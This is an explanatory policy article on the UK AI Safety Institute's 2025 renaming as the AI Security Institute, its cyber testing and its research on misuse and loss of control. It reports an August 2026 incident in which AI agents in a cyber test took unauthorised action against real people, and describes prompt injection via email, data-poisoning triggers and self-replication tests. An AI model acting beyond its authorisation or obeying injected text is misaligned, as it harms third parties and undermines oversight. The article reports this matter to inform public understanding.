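# The United Kingdom's shift from AI safety to AI security and its emphasis on cyber threats

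## The two institutions and the terms of the debate

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, to find out what harm they could do. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025, when ministers tied its work more closely to national security and crime and named cyber attacks among the dangers. The UK already had an authority on cyber attacks, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC mostly studies attackers and the networks they break into, rather than AI models.

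### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The taskforce's job was to hire researchers who could judge the risks of such models from inside government. After eighteen weeks, it reported having 11 partner organisations, whose expertise already included cybersecurity as well as biosecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

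Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October 2023, as his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, recorded in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). It opened on 2 November, at the close of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries signed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States. A smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading AI companies to collaborate on safety evaluations, which systematically test what a model can do and how it behaves. The institute took over the taskforce's research, while the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the science and technology department. The institute was also in that department at first, but is now part of the Cabinet Office.

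The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out a wide founding remit for AISI. The first area for testing was whether a model could help malicious people, and the examples began with cyber crime, followed by chemistry, biology and disinformation. The second was harm to society through biased outputs, loss of privacy, psychological effects and damage to trust in institutions. AISI was also to test the safeguards that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests, and to examine how well developers protected the models themselves. The last area was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. AISI was to look for warning signs, such as an ability to deceive operators or to make copies of itself without help.

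National security was part of the case for creating a state institute. The UK government argued that only governments could run some of these tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A private laboratory cannot easily check a model's answer about a weapon if the correct answer is secret.

AISI is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe and has no say in whether a company releases one. Its access to unreleased models depends on developers' goodwill. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. In September 2025 AISI still described its work with the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but with other models it sees only what the developer agrees to show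 it. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and now has more than 100 technical staff.

### The cyber centre and the other partners

The government formed the NCSC in 2016 from parts of GCHQ, the security service MI5 and other departments. The NCSC publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps victims contain attacks and restore their systems. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in April 2026 that the country was dealing with four nationally significant incidents a week and that investigators had traced most of them to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

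The centre also writes short assessments of how a threat will develop, using a fixed set of terms for probability. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and public sources, so readers outside government see the judgements but not all of the evidence. AISI mostly reports tests, giving the number of tasks and the success rate, and outsiders can at least see how the researchers reached the result.

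In a letter to Parliament about the new name, Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, described the roles of other bodies. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, works with an AISI team to research criminal misuse. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps AISI assess models' abilities in "dual-use" science, which has both peaceful and hostile uses. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government, universities and companies announced in November 2024 (LASR, 2024), studies threats to and from AI systems.

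### What "safety" and "security" cover

People use "safety" and "security" for at least four different problems. An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended, from a plain accident to loss of control. A person can misuse a working model for a hostile or criminal purpose. Someone can attack the AI system itself, for example by stealing the model or tampering with its training data. AI can also cause diffuse harm to society, as when a tool for screening job applicants treats one group unfairly.

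Which word covers which problem has changed. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. AI security had a much smaller meaning, the protection of AI systems from attackers. On those definitions a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious software poses a safety problem, and a criminal who steals the chatbot's parameters poses a security problem. (Both were in the institute's scope.)

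By February 2025 Kyle was using "security" for serious risks related to national security and crime, and his examples were weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of these kinds of misuse had counted as safety issues fifteen months earlier. Kyle's letter also still covered dangers that come from the models themselves, but put bias and freedom of speech outside the institute's focus. The older technical sense of "AI security" is still in use, so in a British policy document the phrase can mean protection from AI, protection of AI, or both.

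The problems also overlap. In August 2026, during a routine cyber test at AISI, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with software tools) took sustained action against real people and organisations. This was a failure of control, because AISI had not authorised it, and also a cyber attack, though the distinction would have mattered little to the people targeted.

An attack on an AI system can likewise give the attacker access to everything connected to it. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward confidential files. This is called prompt injection. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, lists it among the techniques that already let attackers reach wider systems through an AI system.

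A model trained on data that someone has tampered with, known as "data poisoning", can behave normally until a trigger sets it off. It then acts against its operators' intentions, and they may find it hard to tell whether the cause was sabotage or an accident of training. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

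Persuasion appears twice in the founding remit, once as a tool for malicious people and once as a harm to society. The same ability to change minds could make a model useful to a foreign disinformation campaign or lead it to mislead ordinary users with no hostile person involved. If "social harms" were taken out of an institute's remit, much of the research would therefore have to continue under the heading of misuse.

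### How a cyber attack unfolds

Take an imaginary company of two hundred people that makes pump controllers for water utilities. An attacker starts with reconnaissance, which is research on the target. LinkedIn profiles show who runs the company's network. One of those people once asked a question on a technical support forum and gave away which remote-access software the company uses, and a scan of its internet-facing machines confirms the version. (These are methods that the NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide for organisations, describes.)

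That version has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The software's maker issued a fix two weeks ago, which makes this a known vulnerability, but the company has not installed it. The attacker runs an exploit, code that uses the flaw, and gains access. A two-week delay is long enough to matter because, according to the NCSC, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days by 2025.

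If the company had installed the fix, the attacker would have needed another way in, such as a zero-day. This is a vulnerability for which no security fix exists yet, so attackers can use it even against a well-maintained system. When the NCSC wrote its guide, some zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and the buyers tended to be capable, well-funded attackers. Once a zero-day becomes public, others copy the exploit, and it can become a common tool within days. Social engineering, which means manipulating people, is much cheaper. For example, an employee might get a convincing email about a password reset and type the password into a fake page.

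The attacker now controls one computer, probably an unimportant one, and next tries to move through the network, which specialists call lateral movement. The attacker uses the employee's access rights to look around, hoping to find an administrator's account. With that account, the attacker can take over more machines and even switch off the monitoring that might raise an alarm. A careful attacker also sets up a way to get back in later.

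In the last step, called exfiltration, the attacker steals copies of product designs, customer records and stored passwords. A criminal might then use ransomware, encrypting the company's files and demanding payment to restore them. A hostile state might be more interested in the company's customers, because water utilities are part of critical national infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder could alter the controllers' software before delivery and reach the utilities without attacking them directly.

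In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, equivalent to about 612,000 firms. The figure excludes incidents that businesses did not notice. It also covers every kind of breach or attack, not only those in which intruders took data.

The stages of a cyberattack require different skills, and AI can help with one and be useless at another, so the NCSC rated them separately in its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. A model that writes good fraudulent emails helps an attacker gain first access, but one that could go from reconnaissance to exfiltration on its own would be a far more serious threat. A test of one skill is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

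### Cyber tests before the change of name

AISI was testing AI models for hacking ability well before its name included "security". In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a later report on one of Anthropic's models, AISI says it has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. It published its first detailed results on 20 May 2024, from tests of five unnamed, publicly available language models. One reason it gave for the cyber tests was the danger of attacks on critical national infrastructure.

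The researchers used capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking exercises that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. They took 83 public tasks aimed at high-school students and 12 aimed at university students. Because a model may have seen solutions to public tasks in its training data, experts also wrote 10 private ones. Each model could run code and edit files, and it needed to succeed in only one of three attempts at a task.

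The best models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar program did but made no progress on any other type of problem. Scores on the private tasks were similar, which suggests that the models were not just recalling answers. Ten tasks is a small sample, though, and AISI noted that exercises written for teaching may not cover the skills that matter most in real attacks. Still, it seems fair to conclude that models in spring 2024 had a beginner's skills at single steps.

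The other tests in the update covered much of the rest of the remit. Most of the models answered more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology about as well as experts with PhD-level training. When tested as agents, the two best models completed between 20% and 40% of the software and similar tasks that would take an expert under an hour. They completed none of the longer tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. In the safeguards tests, simple attacks got every model tested to comply with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries.

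AISI's first technical report had no results on bias or on trust in institutions, although the institute said it was researching how AI systems affect their users. The report covered only a selection of AISI's work, but nearly everything in it would have fitted under the institute's later name.

AISI was also already planning harder cyber tests with the government's national security experts. Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) gave the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* on 9 February 2025, five days before the renaming. Ghanem explained that the institute was moving beyond capture-the-flag tasks because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real intruder has to evade. AISI was instead building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack with many linked steps.

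## The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 in a speech to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The government issued a press release the same day. Ten days later, Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The four texts share much of their wording, but they differ widely on whether the institute would still study AI systems that escape human control, and slightly on whether it was giving anything up.

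### The weeks before Munich

In January the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build up the British AI industry and spread the use of AI across the economy. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the plan made little mention of safety. But the plan did recommend strengthening the institute in a way that would not impede growth, according to a House of Lords speech republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026).

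The AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, ended on 11 February. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which also covered unequal access to the technology and its demand for energy. The UK and the United States did not sign. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government said it agreed with much of the text but complained that it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

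Axios (2025) reported that JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* mentioned reports that Washington disliked the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", the British because the text was too vague. Downing Street denied following the United States and said it had acted in the national interest.

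Ministers stuck to this account. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, Clark (2025) added that British negotiators had worked hard for wording that balanced opportunity with security. Twycross (2025) pointed out in a letter to a member of the Lords that the UK had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which makes it less likely that the environmental language was the obstacle. When Baroness Kramer asked in April which words the government had wanted to remove, the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). There may have been no such words, because the government's stated complaint was about what the declaration left out.

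UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the government was risking its reputation as a leader on trustworthy AI. Three days after the refusal, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### What Kyle announced

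The UK government's press release was titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. (The Plan for Change is a list of targets that the Labour government hopes to meet before the next election.) Apart from the name, the clearest change was a new criminal misuse team inside the institute, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. The government also promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, LASR and the NCSC. This was partly a continuation, since AISI was already planning cyber tests with national security experts. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, described the partnership as "deepening".

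The government listed cyber attacks as one of several dangers, after chemical and biological weapons and before fraud and child sexual abuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats. This is an overstatement, because none of the four texts puts cyber attacks ahead of the other forms of misuse.

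The most disputed sentence in the press release was that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said that its work "won't change". Both can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before, which is what Kyle told Parliament in a written statement on 24 February. Kyle (2025) said that the name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had, and that its work did not "centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This is milder than the wording in the press release, because the institute could still do some work on these topics without centring on them.

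The mention of free speech is odd. The institute's 2023 remit included disinformation and damage to trust in institutions, but no role in deciding what people may say. Kyle seems to have been reassuring someone who suspected that the institute had such a role.

The press release left open who would now handle bias. In both the written statement and the letter, Kyle pointed to two other programmes in the science and technology department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of dealing with discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. This partly answers the objection, but Kyle did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias. AISI was better placed to do that because it had early access to models.

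The texts differ most on loss of control. The press release does not mention it. All its examples involve a person using AI to do harm, and its closest reference to a broader category is to "the most serious risks posed by the technology". Someone who read only the press release could easily conclude that the government had lost interest in dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune report first published the evening before the speech, Meyer (2025) wrote that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok".

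In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, however, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He spoke of AI agents that could act "of their own accord" and said that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". The worst case, he said, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

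The two texts for Parliament fall in between. Both cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Kyle's written statement called the institute "critical" to dealing with these risks. Neither text mentions AGI, and both drop the word "catastrophic", but the institute's work still formally included harm that does not come from malicious users.

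In the speech, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a very capable open-weight model. He said the results would go to allies and not to the public, but AISI has continued to publish many of its findings, so this cannot have applied to everything. Kyle also promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

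Kyle's case for the new name relied on research the institute had done before the renaming. To show that the dangers were real, he used its test results on chemistry, biology and safeguards, early versions of which AISI had published in May 2024.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced a partnership with Anthropic. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it the day before. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is short and has no legal force. The two sides would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The government would use Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's Claude models at work,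 to follow AI's effect on the economy.

Under one clause, AISI and Anthropic were to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The science and technology department, which then included AISI, was therefore responsible for testing Anthropic's models and also wanted the company's help with public services. This gave the government another reason to keep the goodwill on which AISI's early access to models depended.

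The department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for job seekers. OpenAI (2025) announced a similar memorandum in July, which Kyle also signed.

### Objections and replies

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected at the greatest length. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, accepted that national security was an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. He said that somebody still had to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment, and that it was unclear who would.

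Birtwistle also drew on the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle had cited for the danger from the models themselves. The report treats discrimination and loss of privacy as established harms of AI. Kyle used its warning about future dangers but left these present harms to other parts of the department. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also reported a practical argument. Biased systems had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and Birtwistle thought that inaction could turn the public against AI. If that is right, neglecting bias would also harm the growth policy.

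Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried most about the data developers use to train their models. He feared that if the government lost interest in this data, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about it in private.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. The institute is an American research group that often criticises the industry. Khlaaf thought such use dangerous in itself, because the models have security weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to systems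 being approved before they were ready. Khlaaf also held that testing had to be independent of partnerships with industry. The statement did not name Anthropic, but this point readily brings to mind the Anthropic announcement made the same day.

A different objection came from people who worried mainly about the technology going wrong. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took the institute's new scope to be harms with "a clear perpetrator". It compared this to worrying only about the pilot and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. A model that malfunctioned while running an electricity grid could do enormous damage without any attacker. This is a good argument against a remit limited to misuse, but Kyle's Munich speech shows that he was not proposing one.

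Hogarth, the institute's chair, responded similarly, saying in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, published on the day of the renaming, quoted a further comment from Hogarth that bad actors were not the only concern and that AISI still took the control of "AGI-like systems" seriously. Neither remark addressed bias. According to SC UK's *More Than a Name*, a government spokesperson said that the mandate was "now crystal clear" and put the institute where the public expected it to be. Birtwistle had claimed that the public expected the opposite. Kyle also appealed to public expectations in the letter to Onwurah, but cited no survey.

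Some people welcomed the narrower remit. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued that the change was a return to catastrophic risks. In 2023 there had been strong pressure to treat bias and ethics as part of "AI safety". Transformer argued that this had made it harder to get anything done about safety, because American Republicans who objected to one part of a broad package would reject all of it. It considered work on bias important but saw no political prospects for it in the near future, so it favoured protecting the rest under a less partisan name. This argument is about tactics and does not show that bias matters less. It is also weaker in Britain, where Labour had a large majority and did not need opposition votes.

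The security industry was mostly pleased. Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic called the change pragmatic and reassuring, but said its value would depend on the safeguards and regulation that followed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was not much concerned about the institute's new name. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

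### Why the government changed the name

Kyle explained the change by saying that the old name had described the institute badly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants governments to promote AI, disliked the whole announcement and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice. But it agreed in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber attacks, and concluded that the new label "achieves little". AISI's first technical results, which had nothing on bias, also support Kyle's explanation.

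But the old remit was wider than Kyle suggested and included bias, though that may have been a small part of the work. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quoted the institute's founding aim, which was to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Meyer found that the institute had also invited applications for research grants on social harms, including the danger that AI would reinforce bias in transport or emergency services.

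Many journalists instead attributed the renaming to American influence. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented it as a step to align Britain with the United States, and Transformer described it as "attempting to suck up to Trump". The timing and some of the language fit this explanation. In a statement that Axios received in advance, Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", wording similar to that of Vance's speech. That line is missing from the release on the government's website. The disclaimer about free speech also makes more sense if it was meant for an American audience, since Vance had warned in Paris against AI as a tool of "authoritarian censorship".

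The government had also promised a bill to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but it had not appeared. Jackson reported that anonymous Labour sources blamed the delay on a wish to please the Trump administration. Onwurah's committee asked Vallance whether American criticism of European regulation was the reason. The department replied that it still intended to legislate.

All of this is circumstantial, and some evidence points the other way. Days before the renaming, Kyle had told The Times that the testing agreements would become compulsory and that Trump would not object. Kyle also told an international audience that loss of control would be a catastrophe, although Vance had dismissed worries about safety. The government probably chose wording that would not displease Washington and kept most of the substance of its policy.

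The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick went further than Kyle, attacking "censorship and regulations" and telling the center to resist burdensome foreign rules. But the risks it was to focus on (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) were close to the British list. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the center early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

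The renaming also openly served the government's growth policy. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, so research on the dangers would speed up adoption. That explains the promise about market access and the decision to announce the Anthropic deal in the same release. It does not explain why the government dropped the word "safety", since a safety institute can also build trust. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, was still complaining in the Lords that ministers had moved from talking about safety to talking about growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

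The best evidence that the institute's remit narrowed comes from its website. Politico compared the wording before and after the renaming, and Transformer quoted the results. "Societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" in the list of reasons for testing models, and "public accountability" had been replaced by keeping the public "safe and secure". References to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare" had disappeared. Tech Brew (2025) noted that Politico had found echoes of Vance's speech in the changes. The edits went beyond what a new name required, and the official remit did shrink on the social side. A shorter remit need not mean less research, though, and AISI's later publications are a better guide to that than its website.

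## Whether the institute's work changed

Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change". The first evidence to check this against came on 11 March, when the AI Security Institute published *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The post covered technical work against both misuse and loss of control. It also warned that developers could lose control of highly intelligent systems, a danger the government's press release had not mentioned. The institute published its full research programme on 6 May.

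### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes eleven strands of work. Six deal with particular risks: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mostly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two teams work on measurement, one on the statistics of testing and the other on getting the best performance out of a model so that tests do not underestimate it. The other three work on solutions, which are safeguards, control (restricting and supervising a model that may not share its operators' aims) and alignment (making a model's aims match its operators').

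Of the eleven strands, four are mainly about misuse, three about loss of control and two about society. This count is only a rough guide, because the teams may differ a lot in size. AISI also left the details of its dual-use science out of the document and said it could not publish the full scope of its methods. Even so, a reader of the press release would not have expected three strands to be about AI systems acting against human intentions.

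By then the cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests, and its experts also questioned models by hand to find the most they could do. The team planned to compare beginners who had a model's help with beginners who had only the internet, to learn whether AI lets people attempt attacks they could not otherwise manage. The criminal misuse team, the clearest addition of February 2025, was asking much the same question about other crimes.

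The work on loss of control is more surprising for an institute with "security" in its name. The autonomous systems team borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. It had written 50 tasks to test the separate skills a model would need for self-replication, which means copying itself to other computers without help. The control team mainly studied models that AI companies use internally, which may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure.

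The alignment team looked furthest ahead, seeking ways to keep AI honest "past AGI to superintelligence". It started from the view that no known method reliably stops a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards. Its main tool is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The researchers write out the argument, look for steps that lack evidence, and turn each gap into a problem that a mathematician, for example, could work on.

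In a post on the forum LessWrong the next day, the AI Security Institute's alignment team described its subject as AI systems that autonomously do things that could cause egregious harm and "are not under human control". It is hard to see this as crime prevention. The interest was not new, since in August 2024 the institute had announced a series of safety cases on loss of control. For some steps, the team wants an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that some claim about the model must be true if training has converged, which roughly means that more training would no longer change the model. The proof does not show that training will converge in practice, so the team needs further theory and experiments for that part.

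The societal resilience team was "a new research activity for 2025". It would track risks such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, and instability when many AI agents interact in financial markets, concentrating on sectors where people encounter AI without choosing to. The human influence team studied persuasion, emotional attachment to chatbots, and manipulation too subtle for users to notice. Neither team's list of risks included bias.

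### Publications before and after the renaming

The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists 95 posts from 14 February 2024, a year before the renaming, to 26 October 2026. The table below counts each post once, under the subject that its title and one-line summary suggest. "General" covers testing methods, software tools, partnerships, news about the institute and posts on several risks at once. A post about a model acting against instructions counts as loss of control, even if it did so in a cyber test.

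| Subject | Year before the renaming | Year after | 14 February to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Society and human influence | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| General | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 39 |

In its first year under the new name, AISI published no post mainly about AI models' hacking ability. A September 2025 post written with the NCSC covered how outsiders should report weaknesses in AI safeguards. A run of cyber posts began about a year after the renaming, mostly reporting tests of new models. Those models had become much better at hacking, which seems a likelier reason for the posts than the change of name.

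Posts on loss of control rose from two to seven in the year after the renaming. The later figure of eleven is less certain, because five of those posts, including the report on the August 2026 incident, also concern hacking. If those five were counted as cyber posts, the last column would have fourteen on cyber and six on loss of control.

Counting posts doesn't measure staff time or money. It gives a short partnership notice the same weight as a large experiment and leaves out classified work. The omission probably matters most for chemistry and biology, where three posts in almost three years must understate the effort. In 2024 the institute was very young and wrote mostly about itself, its tools and its partners, so the number of posts on most other subjects would probably have grown whatever it was called.

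The posts also show continuity. In November 2025, AISI described its tests for misalignment on three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of them not yet released. In April 2026, it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Other posts covered how well people and software can oversee AI agents, and a May 2026 report examined whether such oversight would become harder.

Research on persuasion also continued. In September 2025, AISI published a large study of people who use chatbots for political information, and that December the journal *Science* published AISI's experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. This work fits a security remit because of foreign disinformation. Some of the other research hardly fits that remit. One paper looked at how the phrasing of a question affects sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A pilot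 study with the government's Future of Work Unit measured whether AI makes people more productive at common workplace tasks.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combines two years of test results from more than 30 models. Testing began in November 2023, so the report's trend lines cover the periods before and after the institute was renamed. The institute could draw them only because it kept testing the same kinds of ability.

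Chemistry and biology showed some of the largest changes. Most models roughly matched PhD-level experts in May 2024, and by late 2025 the best were up to 60% above the expert baseline. AISI found that non-experts with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment as those with only the internet. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

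In late 2023, models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40% of them. The length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Their success rate in the self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

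AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. It also reported that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people were trusting AI agents with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets. These findings appeared under "societal impacts", a phrase AISI had dropped from a list on its website around the time of the renaming and now used again as the name of one of its six areas of testing.

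### Grants for outside researchers

The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI set up in July 2025 with over £15 million, is perhaps the best evidence that loss of control remained a priority. It offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

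One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on AISI's advisory board. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is applying the theory of incentives to AI. It is studying, for example, whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers. A third project, at Stanford, is testing a training method that should give more predictable results.

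Some of this money is private. The funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI tests models from several of these companies, so Khlaaf's argument for keeping testing independent of partnerships with industry applies here too. The government nonetheless publicised the fund in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, where ministers presented alignment as a way to build public trust in AI, much as Kyle had presented security a year earlier.

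AISI's grants for research on society were much smaller. Its systemic safety programme, in which Meyer found an invitation to study bias, had opened in October 2024 and offered up to £200,000 per project. The programme continued after the renaming, and AISI announced 20 awards in April 2025. In *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, Cummings (2026) put their total value at about £4 million and reported plans for later rounds with larger awards. AISI had not announced one on its blog by late October 2026.

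The institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit of £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described the fund's subjects as areas critical to national security, such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. A researcher who studies AI in hospitals or power grids could probably apply to either programme, but one who studies discrimination would find it much harder to fit the Challenge Fund.

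### What happened to the work on bias

None of the 95 posts, including the 23 from before the renaming, is mainly about bias or discrimination. This supports Kyle's statement that the institute's work had never centred on bias. But the founding remit and the grant invitation show that AISI had intended to do some work on it.

Kyle answered that other programmes in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would handle biased AI systems. The achievements the department listed for 2025–26 under "technology you can trust" include online safety, cyber security and AISI's Trends Report, but nothing on biased AI systems (DSIT, 2026). The summary may have left out a small programme, so this does not prove that the work stopped.

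Kyle had also pointed to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks that AI products are trustworthy. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that no public body is better placed than AISI to support the companies that do these checks. They add that this would take AISI beyond its remit "as a security research body" and would need a deliberate political decision. If they are right, the division Kyle described between AISI and the rest of the department was still in place in November 2026.

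### Money and staff

AISI has published only scattered figures on its size. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, and DSIT reported over 100 for the year to March 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It also names Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, as interim director, a sign of how close the institute had come to the intelligence agencies.

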